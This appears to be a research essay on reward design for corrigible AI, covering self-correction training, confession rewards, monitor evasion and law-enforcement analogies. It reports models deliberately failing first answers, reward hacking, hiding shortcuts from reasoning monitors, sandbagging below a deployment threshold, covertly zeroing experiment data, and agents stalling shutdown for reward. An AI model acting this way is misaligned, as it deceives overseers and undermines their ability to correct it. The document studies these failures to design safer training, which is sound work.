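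When manipulation lowers the agent's utility only slightly, developers may have to choose which error to risk. Suppose it lowers utility by 0.1, and carrying on is equally likely to be worth 97 or 103. The safe rewards are between 96 and 97.01 in the first case and between 102 and 103.01 in the second, so no reward is safe in both. A reward of 96.5 gives the agent a reason to prevent the press if the true value is 103, while a reward of 102.5 gives it a reason to cause one if the true value is 97.

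An insurer would choose the low figure, because a customer who loses a little in a fire will take more care to avoid one. A low shutdown reward can also make an agent more careful, if doing good work is the easiest way to avoid a button press. But a customer with decent insurance still wants the fire brigade to come once a fire has started, whereas a faulty agent with a low shutdown reward would be better off if nobody noticed the fault.

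The low reward is therefore the better choice when the agent cannot easily reach the button or hide its faults, and when the acts that would get it pressed could do lasting damage. One example is a system that runs a chemical plant while an independent team watches the instruments. A reward that is slightly too low gives this system a motive to avoid correction but little ability to act on it, whereas one that is too high could lead it to cause an accident.

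The high reward is better when faults are minor and easy to reverse but the agent could hide them from everyone who might press the button. If developers set the reward too high, a coding agent may break tests until somebody stops it, and the developers will soon find out. If they set it too low, the agent may hide its broken tests, and the developers could go on trusting its code for months.

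## Rewarding recovery from one's own mistakes

Developers may want to reward a coding agent for repairing its own broken tests, since this saves them from having to stop it. But an agent that starts badly has more to repair, and so can earn more reward. Suppose a cleaning agent earns a reward of 10 for each mess it removes. Once the room is tidy, it can earn nothing more, so it tips out the bin and cleans up again. Factories that earned carbon credits for destroying a waste gas had a similar reason to produce more of it.

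*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an early case from machine learning. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. The agent learned to ride in circles, earning reward each time it approached the goal without ever reaching it.

### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to prevent such loops in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for better states. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

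$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor on later rewards. Apart from the discount, the agent earns for reaching a better state exactly what it pays for leaving it.

Suppose a tidy room has a potential of 10, a messy one has a potential of 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Tipping out the bin gives a reward of 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. Cleaning up gives 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, which is discounted to 8.1 because it comes a step later. The loop's total is therefore −1.9. An agent that leaves the room tidy for the same two steps gets −1 each time, the second discounted to −0.9, also totaling −1.9, so the agent gains nothing by making a mess. Under the original scheme, which gave a reward of 10 for cleaning and no penalty for the mess, the loop was worth 9.

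Ng, Harada and Russell proved that these added rewards never change which behaviour is best, whatever the ordinary reward is. Over a long run, the potential of each state the agent passes through is added to the total when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot change that. They also proved a converse, that any other scheme of added rewards for moving between states will favour the wrong behaviour in some environment.

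Because of this guarantee, shaping can help an agent learn faster but cannot give it a reason to accept correction. If an agent gets 100 from resisting shutdown and 70 from accepting it, shaping adds the same amount to both totals, so the agent still resists.

### A bonus for the better second answer

Language models often do worse when asked to check their work. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt, but only 41.4% after being told to correct any errors. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the two attempts taught the model to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged, rather than to correct itself.

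Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first trains the second answer while a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have said. The second stage trains both answers, and adds a bonus to the reward for the second one:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ was 10 in training. If the model received all these rewards as one sum, two right answers would earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 1 + $\alpha$. Failing first and then recovering would therefore earn more whenever $\alpha$ was above 1. With $\alpha$ at 10, a wrong first answer would have a higher expected reward than two certain right answers as long as the model had more than about an 18% chance of correcting it.

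The bonus is like half of a shaping reward. It subtracts $\alpha r_1$ when the model moves on from a right first answer, but that amount was never added when the model reached the answer. If the missing $\alpha r_1$ were added, two right answers would give a total reward of $2 + \alpha$ and a wrong answer followed by a right one would give $1 + \alpha$, so failing first would always reduce the total by 1.

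SCoRe avoids the problem in a different way, by crediting each answer only with its own immediate reward, as Kumar and colleagues mention in an appendix. The first answer then receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of any later bonus. The table shows the credit the first answer would receive under three arrangements.

| First answer, second answer | All rewards summed, α = 10 | SCoRe as trained | Later reward discounted at 0.8, α = 1 |
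|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Wrong, right | 11 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Right, wrong | −9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows a test from the same appendix, in which the first answer received credit for what came later. The model stopped correcting itself, much as it had under ordinary training. This result doesn't show whether models will fail on purpose, because with a discount of 0.8, failing first increases the total reward only if $\alpha$ is above 1.25. Kumar and colleagues don't report a test above that threshold, so the incentive to fail first in SCoRe has been calculated but not observed.

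The results fit the calculation for SCoRe as trained. In mathematics, first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, and it reached the same figure when Kumar and colleagues left out the bonus. On 164 programming problems, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems.

Later attempts to reproduce SCoRe gave mixed results. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained two other models this way with the same bonus weight of 10, and average first-answer accuracy rose for both, from 53.3% to 55.3% and from 27.0% to 32.9%. In *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, Wang, Guo and colleagues applied SCoRe to a model that answers questions about images, and its average over eight tests fell from 55.4% to 51.8%. On the test with the largest fall, first answers dropped from 54.3% to 39.4% and second answers recovered only to 45.3%. If the model had learned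 to get first answers wrong so that it could correct them, second answers should have recovered more than that, so the training had probably just made the model worse.

### Models that learned to fail first

Wang and colleagues also report the clearest case of the failure. They gave each pair of answers a single reward, compared several pairs for the same question, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. When they rewarded a corrected mistake more than two right answers, the accuracy of first answers collapsed. When they rewarded two right answers more, the model hardly improved between its first and second answers. In a separate test that rewarded both equally, second answers were slightly less accurate than first ones, at 53.8% against 55.1%.

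These outcomes resemble those of a shutdown reward set too high or too low. With every fixed reward Wang and colleagues tried, the model either failed to correct its mistakes or made more of them. The setup didn't separately penalize a wrong first answer, so no range of rewards was safe.

Wang and colleagues address this by changing the reward as the model learns. If the model gets a question wrong more often than a threshold, 60% in their illustration, the reward is larger for correcting a mistake than for answering correctly twice. Below the threshold, it is larger for answering correctly twice. At an error rate of 50%, the reward is 1.1 for two correct answers and 0.9 for a correction. By the same formula, the rewards at 80% are 0.8 and 1.2. On hard questions, the reward therefore still favors failing first, and the model's failures help keep the error rate above the threshold. To counter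 this, Wang and colleagues add an extra penalty that keeps first answers closer to the original model's whenever the reward for correction is larger. Without this penalty, first-answer accuracy averaged 56.2% instead of 57.6%, so the changing reward seems to prevent most of the damage by itself.

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, saw the same failure in models with about a billion parameters. When they rewarded only the gain, $r_2 - r_1$, training often raised it by making the first answer worse. Their solution adds back part of the reward for the first answer, so that the total comes to

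$$R = r_2 - (1-\gamma)\,r_1$$

with $\gamma$ set at 0.5. Two right answers now earn 0.5, but a wrong answer followed by a right one still earns 1. The formula still favours failing first, yet the models did not do so. On a set of short Python problems, the first-answer accuracy of one model rose from 9% to 45%, and its second-answer accuracy from about 10% to 54%.

The likely reason is that these small models could barely change their answers. Before training, in 93% of the cases where this model's second answer was wrong, it was almost identical to the first. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the formula gives 0.5 for two right answers and 0 for two wrong ones, so training improves both. When Cho and colleagues rewarded only the gain, such pairs always earned 0, so training could raise the reward only by making the second answer better than the first. A more capable model can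 easily give a wrong answer first and a right one second, so the formula's success with small models is weak evidence that it would be safe with larger ones.

Rewarding a model for finding faults can have the same effect as rewarding it for fixing them. *PAG* (2025) describes a model that answers a question, judges whether its answer is right, and tries again if it judges the answer wrong. In one test, the first answer earned no reward for being correct but shared in the reward for the judgement that followed. The model ended up calling nearly all its answers wrong. According to *PAG*, this happened because the model could give arbitrary first answers and then collect the reward for correctly rejecting them. Training that rewards a model for confessing a fault has to avoid creating the same incentive.

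In these three cases, the researchers used changes in each model's accuracy or judgements during training to infer what it had learned. The models need not have planned anything, since training also reinforces accidental failures.

Even so, these results are stronger evidence of an incentive to need correction than Hudson's experiments, in which agents rewarded for each shutdown did not learn to seek shutdown repeatedly. Here, trained models did produce the failures that qualified them for a reward. But those failures were wrong answers in a training exercise, and the models corrected them themselves, so these experiments do not show how a model would treat a person who could switch it off.

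### Keeping the mistake out of the reward

Abbasloo and Cheng report that deliberately poor first answers also appeared in their work, though they don't say under which reward. In their method, a model answers a question, argues against its own answer, judges whether the objection is right, and then gives a final answer. The final version of the reward gives 1 for a right first answer, 0.4 for a correct judgment, and usually 1 for a right final answer. A right final answer gets 2 instead if both the first answer and the objection were wrong, because the model then has to find the right answer without having seen it.

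A model that is right throughout earns 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4. One that starts with a wrong answer, correctly rejects a wrong objection and then gives the right answer earns 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. Deliberately failing first can therefore at best equal being right throughout, and it earns less on average if there is any chance of not recovering. First-answer accuracy rose in both trained models, from 53.3% to 55.6% in one and from 27.0% to 36.9% in the other.

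The training made one model much harder to mislead, but it also made the model harder to correct, which matters for corrigibility. Abbasloo and Cheng gave the original and trained versions the same first answers and the same objections from other AI models. When the first answer was right and the objection wrong, the trained version ended with the right answer 89% of the time, up from 53% for the original. When the objection was right and the first answer wrong, it did so only 58% of the time, down from 84%. The objections came from other models with no authority over it, so the result may not carry over to instructions from its developers.

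Other methods train the correction separately from the first attempt. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains models to write code that reproduces a chart. In its first stage, the model writes several second attempts based on one shared first attempt, and training adjusts only the second attempts, so the model gains nothing from a bad first attempt. A later stage trains both attempts together. The paper describes an optional bonus for improvement in this stage, which could again reward bad first attempts if it were large enough.

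*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of reward for models that alternate between solving a problem and checking the solution. One depends only on the last solution, so a model neither gains nor loses by failing first. The other scores each step separately, and a wrong solution gets −1 even if the model corrects it later. Before applying these rewards, Ma and colleagues train the model on examples that contain failed attempts, but they don't train it to imitate those attempts, so that it practises finding mistakes but not making them.

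*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) goes further by starting each correction example with a wrong step. Training then favours a continuation that flags and repairs the error over one that carries on. Unlike a look-back date, this method does not reinforce the original error, because training strengthens only the response to it.

### Planting mistakes in conversation

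Someone on an online forum argued that a chatbot might likewise learn to plant an easy mistake in one message to earn credit for correcting it in the next. The writer mentions a cousin who put spelling mistakes into his first drafts on purpose because his school graded pupils on how they corrected their drafts.

The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that the people or models grading the chatbot prefer a corrected mistake to an answer that was right from the start. The second is that the reward for the correction also applies to the earlier message that contained the mistake. The author gives no evidence for the first, beyond suggesting that training for honesty might encourage it, and concedes that the second is usually false. Chatbot training generally rewards only the latest reply, so it would teach a model to correct mistakes but not to make them.

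The author then proposes an indirect route. If developers keep a model's best replies and use them to start the next round of training conversations, a habit of planting mistakes could create the conditions that favor it. Suppose some replies are careful, while others plant small mistakes but fix any they find. After an opening with no mistakes, developers keep 90% of the careful replies and 75% of the others. After an opening that contains a mistake, they keep 70% of the careful replies and all the others. The share of openings with mistakes equals the share of mistake-planting replies in the previous round.

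With these numbers, mistake-planting spreads only if it starts in more than a third of replies. Below that, flawed openings are too rare to make up for the replies that developers reject after clean openings. Careful replies must also be worse at fixing mistakes than mistake-planting ones, but a careful model would presumably correct an error in front of it. The loop is possible, but the author offers it as a hypothesis and has not observed it.

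The direct route is more plausible when training rewards a whole conversation or task at once, as in Wang and colleagues' work. Any reward for the correction is then also credited to the earlier mistakes, so the route depends only on whether the grader gives extra reward for recovery. A coding task scored only on whether the finished program works gives no such extra reward.

### Being paid for steps towards shutdown

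Rewarding progress towards a correction can also keep an agent from ever completing it. Marklund and colleagues study reward functions that give reward for useful steps as if they were valuable in themselves. In their main example, an agent waits in a common state for a chance to move on. It then passes through a middle state, where it receives a reward of -1, and reaches a goal with a large reward before it has to wait again.

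Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designers then mistakenly give the agent a reward of 1 for each step in the middle state, because getting there is a sign of progress. The full cycle now yields the agent 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the middle state yields 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently, and the designers lose 1 per step, the worst possible result for them.

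Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games with reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function gave it reward for being near success.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to an AI system whose developers want it to shut down. If the system earns reward for steps towards shutdown, it may stay on to keep collecting that reward. They present this as a possibility and did not test it.

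Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 each time it closes its programs and 10 for switching itself off afterward. Once the programs are closed, it can switch off, or it can spend one step reopening them and another closing them again. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating this loop forever is worth about 4.7, which is less than 10, so the agent switches off. With a factor of 0.99, the loop is worth about 50, so the agent never switches off. The threshold is about 0.95, and agents more patient than that stay on. Increasing the reward for switching off only moves this threshold, and a large enough increase could give the agent a reason to cause a shutdown that nobody wanted.

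Potential-based shaping removes the loop by penalizing the agent for reopening its programs. The agent's choice then depends only on the reward of 10 for switching off, as if the developers had never rewarded the steps. But the developers have to write that penalty into the reward themselves. When a system instead learns its reward from people's choices, people may prefer a step because of what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a common method of learning from such choices will treat that expected future value as an immediate reward, which the agent can collect without ever finishing.

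## Rewarding confession of a fault

Reporting a fault is separate from repairing it, and developers may want to reward only the reporting. An agent that loses something when it is corrected has a reason to hide its faults, and a reward for reporting them can outweigh that reason. But the agent can also earn the reward by causing a fault and then reporting it.

Suppose an agent loses 5 when its developers correct a fault, 1 when it hides a fault, and 0.1 when it causes one on purpose. If it has no fault and causes none, it gets 0. The table shows what it gets from each option at three levels of reward.

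| Payment for a report | Report an existing fault | Hide an existing fault | Cause a fault and report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −1 | −2.1 |
| 4.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |

With a payment of 3, the agent hides its faults. With 4.5, it reports any fault it has but does not cause new ones, because reporting still leaves it slightly worse off than having no fault. With 6, it causes faults so that it can report them. The safe payments run from 4 to 5.1, and the width of that range equals the loss from hiding a fault plus the loss from causing one. If the agent lost nothing by doing either, only a payment of exactly 5 would be safe.

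Developers can widen this range by making it riskier to hide a fault. Economists who study law enforcement have worked out the limits of this approach.

### Charging slightly less for a report

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement, in which the authorities catch only some offenders. Suppose the fine for dumping waste is 100 and inspectors catch 20% of the factories that do it. Dumping then costs a factory an average of 20 in fines, so a factory dumps only if that saves it more than 20.

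Now suppose the authorities charge 19 to any factory that reports itself. A factory that has already dumped its waste can pay 19 for certain or face an average loss of 20, so it reports. Dumping is now slightly cheaper, but this changes the decision only for factories that would save between 19 and 20 by dumping, which now dump when they would not have before. The closer the charge is to 20, the fewer factories change their decision.

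Under a full pardon, a factory that saves just 1 by dumping could dump, report itself and pay nothing, so the fine would no longer deter anybody. A charge of 10 would deter only factories that save less than 10.

Kaplow and Shavell find two advantages in self-reporting. The authorities don't have to detect the offenders who come forward, and those offenders face a known penalty instead of the risk of a larger one. If 100 factories dump waste and there is no self-reporting, inspectors have to find 20 of them and fine each one 100 to collect 2,000. With self-reporting, all 100 come forward and pay 19 each, for a total of 1,900. The inspectors still have to be able to catch 20% of the factories that stay silent, or the factories would have no reason to report.

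The result holds only if offenders have a good idea of their chance of being caught and trust the authorities to charge only 19 once they have confessed. Reporting must also have no other consequences. If a factory that admits to dumping loses 5 because customers leave, the charge has to be below 15. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, add that the theory covers a single offender whose act brings a benefit only once.

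The same approach could replace the payment in the opening example. Suppose the developers find 20% of the faults the agent hides, and for each one they find, they make the correction and also deduct 20. The agent then loses 1 + 0.2 × 25 = 6 on average by hiding a fault, and 5 by reporting it. It reports without any payment, so it has nothing to gain by causing faults. But the developers would have to know which faults the agent had noticed, or they would also deduct 20 for honest oversights.

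### Pardons for cartels

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high instead of competing. Leniency programmes typically give full immunity or a much smaller fine to the first member that reports itself and supplies evidence, as *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) explains. Such leniency looks like the full pardon that would ruin deterrence in the waste example, but Motta and Polo examine when it can still be worthwhile.

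In their model, a competition authority opens investigations at random and then tries to prove its case. Firms that collude can either stay silent or agree in advance to confess as soon as an investigation opens. Whenever they confess or lose the case, they have to compete for a while, then go back to colluding.

A simplified version with no delays shows the two effects of leniency. Suppose colluding earns each firm an extra 30 per period and the full fine is 100, so a convicted firm loses 130. A firm that confesses gets a full pardon and loses only the extra 30.

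| | Strong authority | Weak authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an investigation | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of proving the case without a confession | 80% | 60% |
| Average gain from colluding silently | −22 | 14.4 |
| Average gain from colluding and confessing | 15 | 24 |

Without the pardon, the strong authority deters the cartel, because the firms would lose 22 on average. The pardon makes colluding worth 15, so the cartel forms. The weak authority cannot deter the cartel with or without the pardon, but the pardon interrupts collusion in 20% of periods instead of 12% and saves the authority the cost of proving its case. The firms also gain, but customers get competitive prices more often.

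Motta and Polo conclude that leniency helps when an authority has too few resources to prevent collusion, and that the authority should then reduce the fine to zero. If the authority is weaker still, leniency stops working. If it had only a 20% chance of proving its case, a firm under investigation would lose less on average by staying silent (26) than by confessing (30).

The discount must also be larger than in Kaplow and Shavell's theory. With a 60% chance of conviction, their rule would let the authority charge a confessing firm almost 60. Here the charge must stay below 48, because confession ends the extra profit for certain, while a silent firm has a 40% chance of keeping it. An AI system partway through a long project would be in a similar position if reporting a fault led its developers to stop the project.

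Whether firms confess also depends on when a pardon is available. From 1978, American firms could avoid criminal sanctions by confessing before an investigation began, and from 1993 they could also do so by confessing afterwards if the authorities had not yet proved the case. In Motta and Polo's model, no firm confesses if pardons are available only before an investigation begins. Under the weak authority in the table, for example, a firm not yet under investigation expects to lose 15.6 by staying silent, about half of what it would lose by confessing.

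Firms could also exploit a pardon that goes only to the first to confess. If four firms take turns confessing first and the other three are each fined 100, each firm pays an average of 75 per conviction instead of 100. Economists have considered paying the first firm a reward. Motta and Polo credit Spagnolo (2000) with analysing this extension of their model, though they think that paying firms for having colluded is generally politically impossible. In the example, a reward of 100 would cut each firm's average net payment to 50. A reward above 300 would exceed the other three firms' total fines, so the four could profit by forming a cartel just to report it.

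Taking turns requires trust, since any firm can report early and collect the reward itself. Rival firms may find it hard to trust each other, and a larger reward makes it harder. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same choices, so they might take turns more easily. A developer who rewarded such copies for reporting each other's faults would therefore need to keep the reward below what the reported copies lose.

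Motta and Polo describe the number of cartel cases that American authorities opened and won in the first years after 1993 as a significant success. We cannot tell from this whether there were fewer cartels, because nobody can count those that stay hidden. A pardon so generous that firms colluded more often and confessed every time would also produce many cases.

### Confessions that do not affect the score for the task

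The economic schemes all tie the penalty for an offence to whether the offender reports it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that separates the two. After a model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a separate confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it got by cheating.

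*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding confessions to an anonymous tip line where offenders can turn themselves in for a reward and still keep the proceeds. Although this resembles a full pardon with a bonus, it adds no incentive to misbehave, because an accurate report earns the same reward, say 1, whether the behaviour was good or bad. Confessing also gives no protection if the judge of the main answer notices the cheating by itself, so that judge deters cheating as much as it did before.

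A model might still gain by misbehaving if honestly admitting a fault earned more than honestly reporting good behaviour. Barak and colleagues point out that a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than the absence of any fault. Suppose accurate admissions therefore score 0.95 on average and accurate claims of good behaviour score 0.85. If training credited the answer with both rewards, a model would gain by planting any fault that lowered its main score by less than 0.1. OpenAI's method credits the confession reward only to the confession, so training does not reinforce the planted fault. SCoRe likewise credited its self-correction bonus only to the correction, not to the first answer.

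Separating the rewards affects only what training reinforces. A model that already cared about its total reward, and could plan across both outputs, would still have a reason to plant the fault. The same network also produces both outputs, so training on confessions could change the answers in ways that separating the rewards does not control. The gain from planting a fault is calculated from assumed scores, and nobody has observed a model trained this way planting faults to get it.

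OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all tests, so the share of its misbehaviour that it failed to confess was higher. If it misbehaved in half the tests, for example, that share would be about 9%. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed a mistake. A penalty for unreported faults, like the deduction of 20 above, would therefore have fallen mainly on honest errors.

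Another experiment used a judge that was easy to fool because it was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length, and as training continued, the judge caught fewer of these failures. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet the model came to admit nearly all of the failures.

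Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the rewards for cheating on a task and for lying in the confession. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show the judge how it did so. Even if a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

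This argument is weaker when a false confession is hard to check. A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* thinks the argument probably holds for present systems but will not hold for long. If a capable system reports that its work is fine, or admits only to something trivial, checking that report can be as hard as checking the work.

It is also unclear how much the training improved honesty, since GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, improved version of the training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure what had happened. The change could reflect greater thoroughness as much as greater honesty.

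Results got worse on one test, which involved deliberate failure. The model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers to stay below that mark. The trained model often admitted that its answers were wrong but didn't say explicitly that it had been avoiding the threshold, and most of the apparent failures to confess were borderline cases of this kind. The missing reason is the most important part of the confession for developers worried about deliberate failure, because a report of wrong answers alone looks the same whether the model could not solve the problems or chose not to.

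Developers will also want to act on what confessions reveal, but *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may become less useful if developers use them to train away the behaviour. Such training favours models that behave well and admit their faults, but also models that behave badly and lie about it. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to find misbehaviour rather than prevent it. Developers could safely use them to fix a faulty test or a badly written instruction, because that does not penalise the model for confessing.

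### Teaching a model to make mistakes so that it can admit them

A model can practise confessing only after it has done something wrong. OpenAI uses the misbehaviour that arises in ordinary training, but Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, deliberately supplied the misbehaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on short conversations in which the model answers a factual question and then says truthfully whether it lied. In half of the conversations, the answer is false.

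The training carried over well to questions about hidden objectives. The researchers gave the model a hidden objective to pursue alongside a user's task, then questioned it about its aims. On a scale where 1 means that questioning identified every hidden objective without a false alarm, the trained model scored 0.98. The original model lied under the same conditions and scored 0. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details from the trained model and none from the original.

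But the training also reinforced the false answers. *Spilling the Beans* acknowledges deliberately lowering the model's accuracy on the training questions so that it would have mistakes to admit. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, report that the model makes more factual mistakes on similar questions afterwards. It makes them because it is imitating the wrong answers in its training examples, not to earn a reward for confessing.

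One possible solution is to leave those answers out of the training, as Ma and colleagues did to keep their self-correcting models from learning to imitate failed attempts. But here, training only on the truthful second replies had almost no effect on later tests. The model already gave truthful second replies in these simple conversations, so there was little dishonesty to correct. Better examples would need to start with situations where the model lies about what it has done.

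In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to raise a flag while they were misbehaving. In their tests, this cut GPT-4.1's rate of successful, undetected misbehaviour from 56% to 6%. The agents learned from examples and were not rewarded for each flag, so the method gives them no incentive to misbehave more often.

Models differ in whether they report their actions without being asked. In 2026, Anthropic found cases of models interfering with AI research experiments they objected to. Several models made unauthorised changes but disclosed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced some of the data an experiment needed with zeros, let the run appear successful and, like firms that wait for an investigation, admitted it only when asked directly. A scheme that relied on voluntary reports would not have revealed this change. The models that disclosed their changes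 had still interfered with the research, so an honest report didn't mean that they had accepted their developers' decision about the experiment.

### Penalising the admission

If a model loses more reward for reporting a fault than for concealing it, training will favour concealment. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run in which this happened. The grader could see the model's written reasoning, so a model that mentioned a shortcut there risked a lower score. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

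Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. Somebody who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have wrongly concluded that its behaviour had greatly improved. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

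The last two figures are shares of the shortcuts, so they understate the change. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it left about 11 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts then rose in line with the features of the solutions, the model took 126 at the end and left about 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning, and not simply longer training, caused the decline in mentions.

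The penalty created the opposite incentive to Kaplow and Shavell's scheme. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points and the grader deducts 8 if the reasoning mentions it. The grader also deducts 8 for an unmentioned shortcut, but catches only 20% of them. A mentioned shortcut then earns 2 points, and an unmentioned one earns 8.4 on average. Both are still worth taking, so the penalty doesn't deter the shortcut, and the model does best by leaving it out of its reasoning.

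*HACKTRACE* (2026) found the same thing with comments in code. It trained a model to write programs and penalised it when a detector that relied on the wording of the code found signs of cheating. At first, the detector scored a cheating program higher than an honest one 96% of the time. After 240 training steps, it did so only 14% of the time. The cheating programs now contained few comments, and 339 of 344 scored too low to be flagged. Cheating had returned, appearing in 46% of the programs that passed their tests. Another detector, not used in training, still recognised 96% of the cheating programs.

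Penalties can work if they depend more on what the model does than on how it describes it. When the researchers used that other detector for the penalty, one penalty strength kept cheating at 0% late in training, although a penalty half as strong did worse. Developers who want models to keep describing their shortcuts could therefore penalise what a program does without penalising the description. They would still need a detector that the model could not learn to evade, and with a perfect detector they would have less need for the description.

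### Paying a system to reveal its goals

Some researchers have proposed paying AI systems to reveal that their goals differ from what their developers intended. The payment might be computing time, or money to spend on something the system values. A misaligned goal can shape a system's behaviour for months without producing any visible error, so a truthful report could be very valuable.

Suppose a misaligned system thinks that staying quiet gives it a 5% chance of achieving something worth 1,000 to it. Silence is then worth 50, so an offer of 60 should persuade it to confess. Deterrence matters less here than in the waste example, because a system does not choose the goals that training gives it. As long as developers keep the offer out of training, it can't make those goals more attractive in advance.

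However, the payment gives other systems a reason to lie. A system that shares its developers' aims could also use 60 to pursue them, so it would gain by claiming to be misaligned. If one system in twenty really is misaligned and all of them claim to be, the developers learn nothing from a claim. They might then retrain an aligned system to remove a goal it never had, and perhaps give it a new fault.

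Checking the claims would help. Suppose developers accept 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and deduct 10 from any system whose claim they reject. A false claim then earns 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 10 = −3 on average, so a sound system stays silent. A true claim earns 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 10 = 53, still more than the 50 from silence. Without the deduction, a false claim would earn 6 and every sound system would make one.

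It is hard to say what evidence would allow such accurate checks. A system could invent a detailed description of its goals. Revealing sabotage hidden in its earlier work would be much stronger evidence, because developers could confirm it, but a reward for doing so would give a system a reason to commit sabotage first. Developers could limit the reward to sabotage committed before they made the offer, but a system that expected an offer could prepare for it, as Indian borrowers seem to have done in the hope of another debt waiver.

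The danger is greater if developers make the offer during training and give reward for confessing. Training would reinforce any claim that earned reward, true or not, so a system could learn to describe itself as misaligned even if it had no misaligned goal. It would be safer to make the offer outside training and keep the responses out of later training data.

The system also has to believe that it will receive the reward. Developers have good reasons to test models with invented offers, but each invented offer makes a real one less credible. If the misaligned system thinks it has only a 50% chance of receiving the reward, the offer of 60 is worth 30 to it, and it does better by staying quiet.

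## When seeking correction is the right behaviour

A system that reports a serious fault in itself is often, in effect, asking its developers to stop it. Soares and colleagues seem to rule this out with their third requirement, that the agent must have no incentive to cause its shutdown button to be pressed in any way. Yet under their definition, a corrigible agent should tell its programmers when a safety measure such as the button has broken, and they note that an action can make a press more likely without being manipulative.

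### Asking, exaggerating and creating

Suppose a coding agent's work is worth 100 to its developers if it is sound and −400 if it contains a serious fault, while stopping the agent is worth 0. The developers do better to stop it whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%, because at 20% the expected value of letting it continue is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0. They normally assume a 10% chance, which makes letting it continue worth 50. Then the agent tells them the chance is 30%, and they stop it. The table gives three things the agent might have done before sending that message.

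| What the agent did | True chance of a fault | Value of carrying on | Effect on the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found signs of a fault and asked them to stop it | 30% | −50 | gain 50 |
| Exaggerated the risk | 10% | 50 | lose 50 |
| Created the risk, then reported it | 10%, raised to 30% | 50, lowered to −50 | lose 50 |

The developers see the same message in each case, and checking the work would reveal only whether the agent had exaggerated the risk. When the agent has created the risk, its message is true and stopping is the right decision, but the developers are still 50 worse off than if the agent had left its work alone.

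An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to exaggerate risks or sabotage its work, but it also has no reason to ask for correction. If it notices a 30% risk that the developers don't know about and keeps quiet, they carry on and lose 50 on average.

### Dropping the ban on causing shutdown requests

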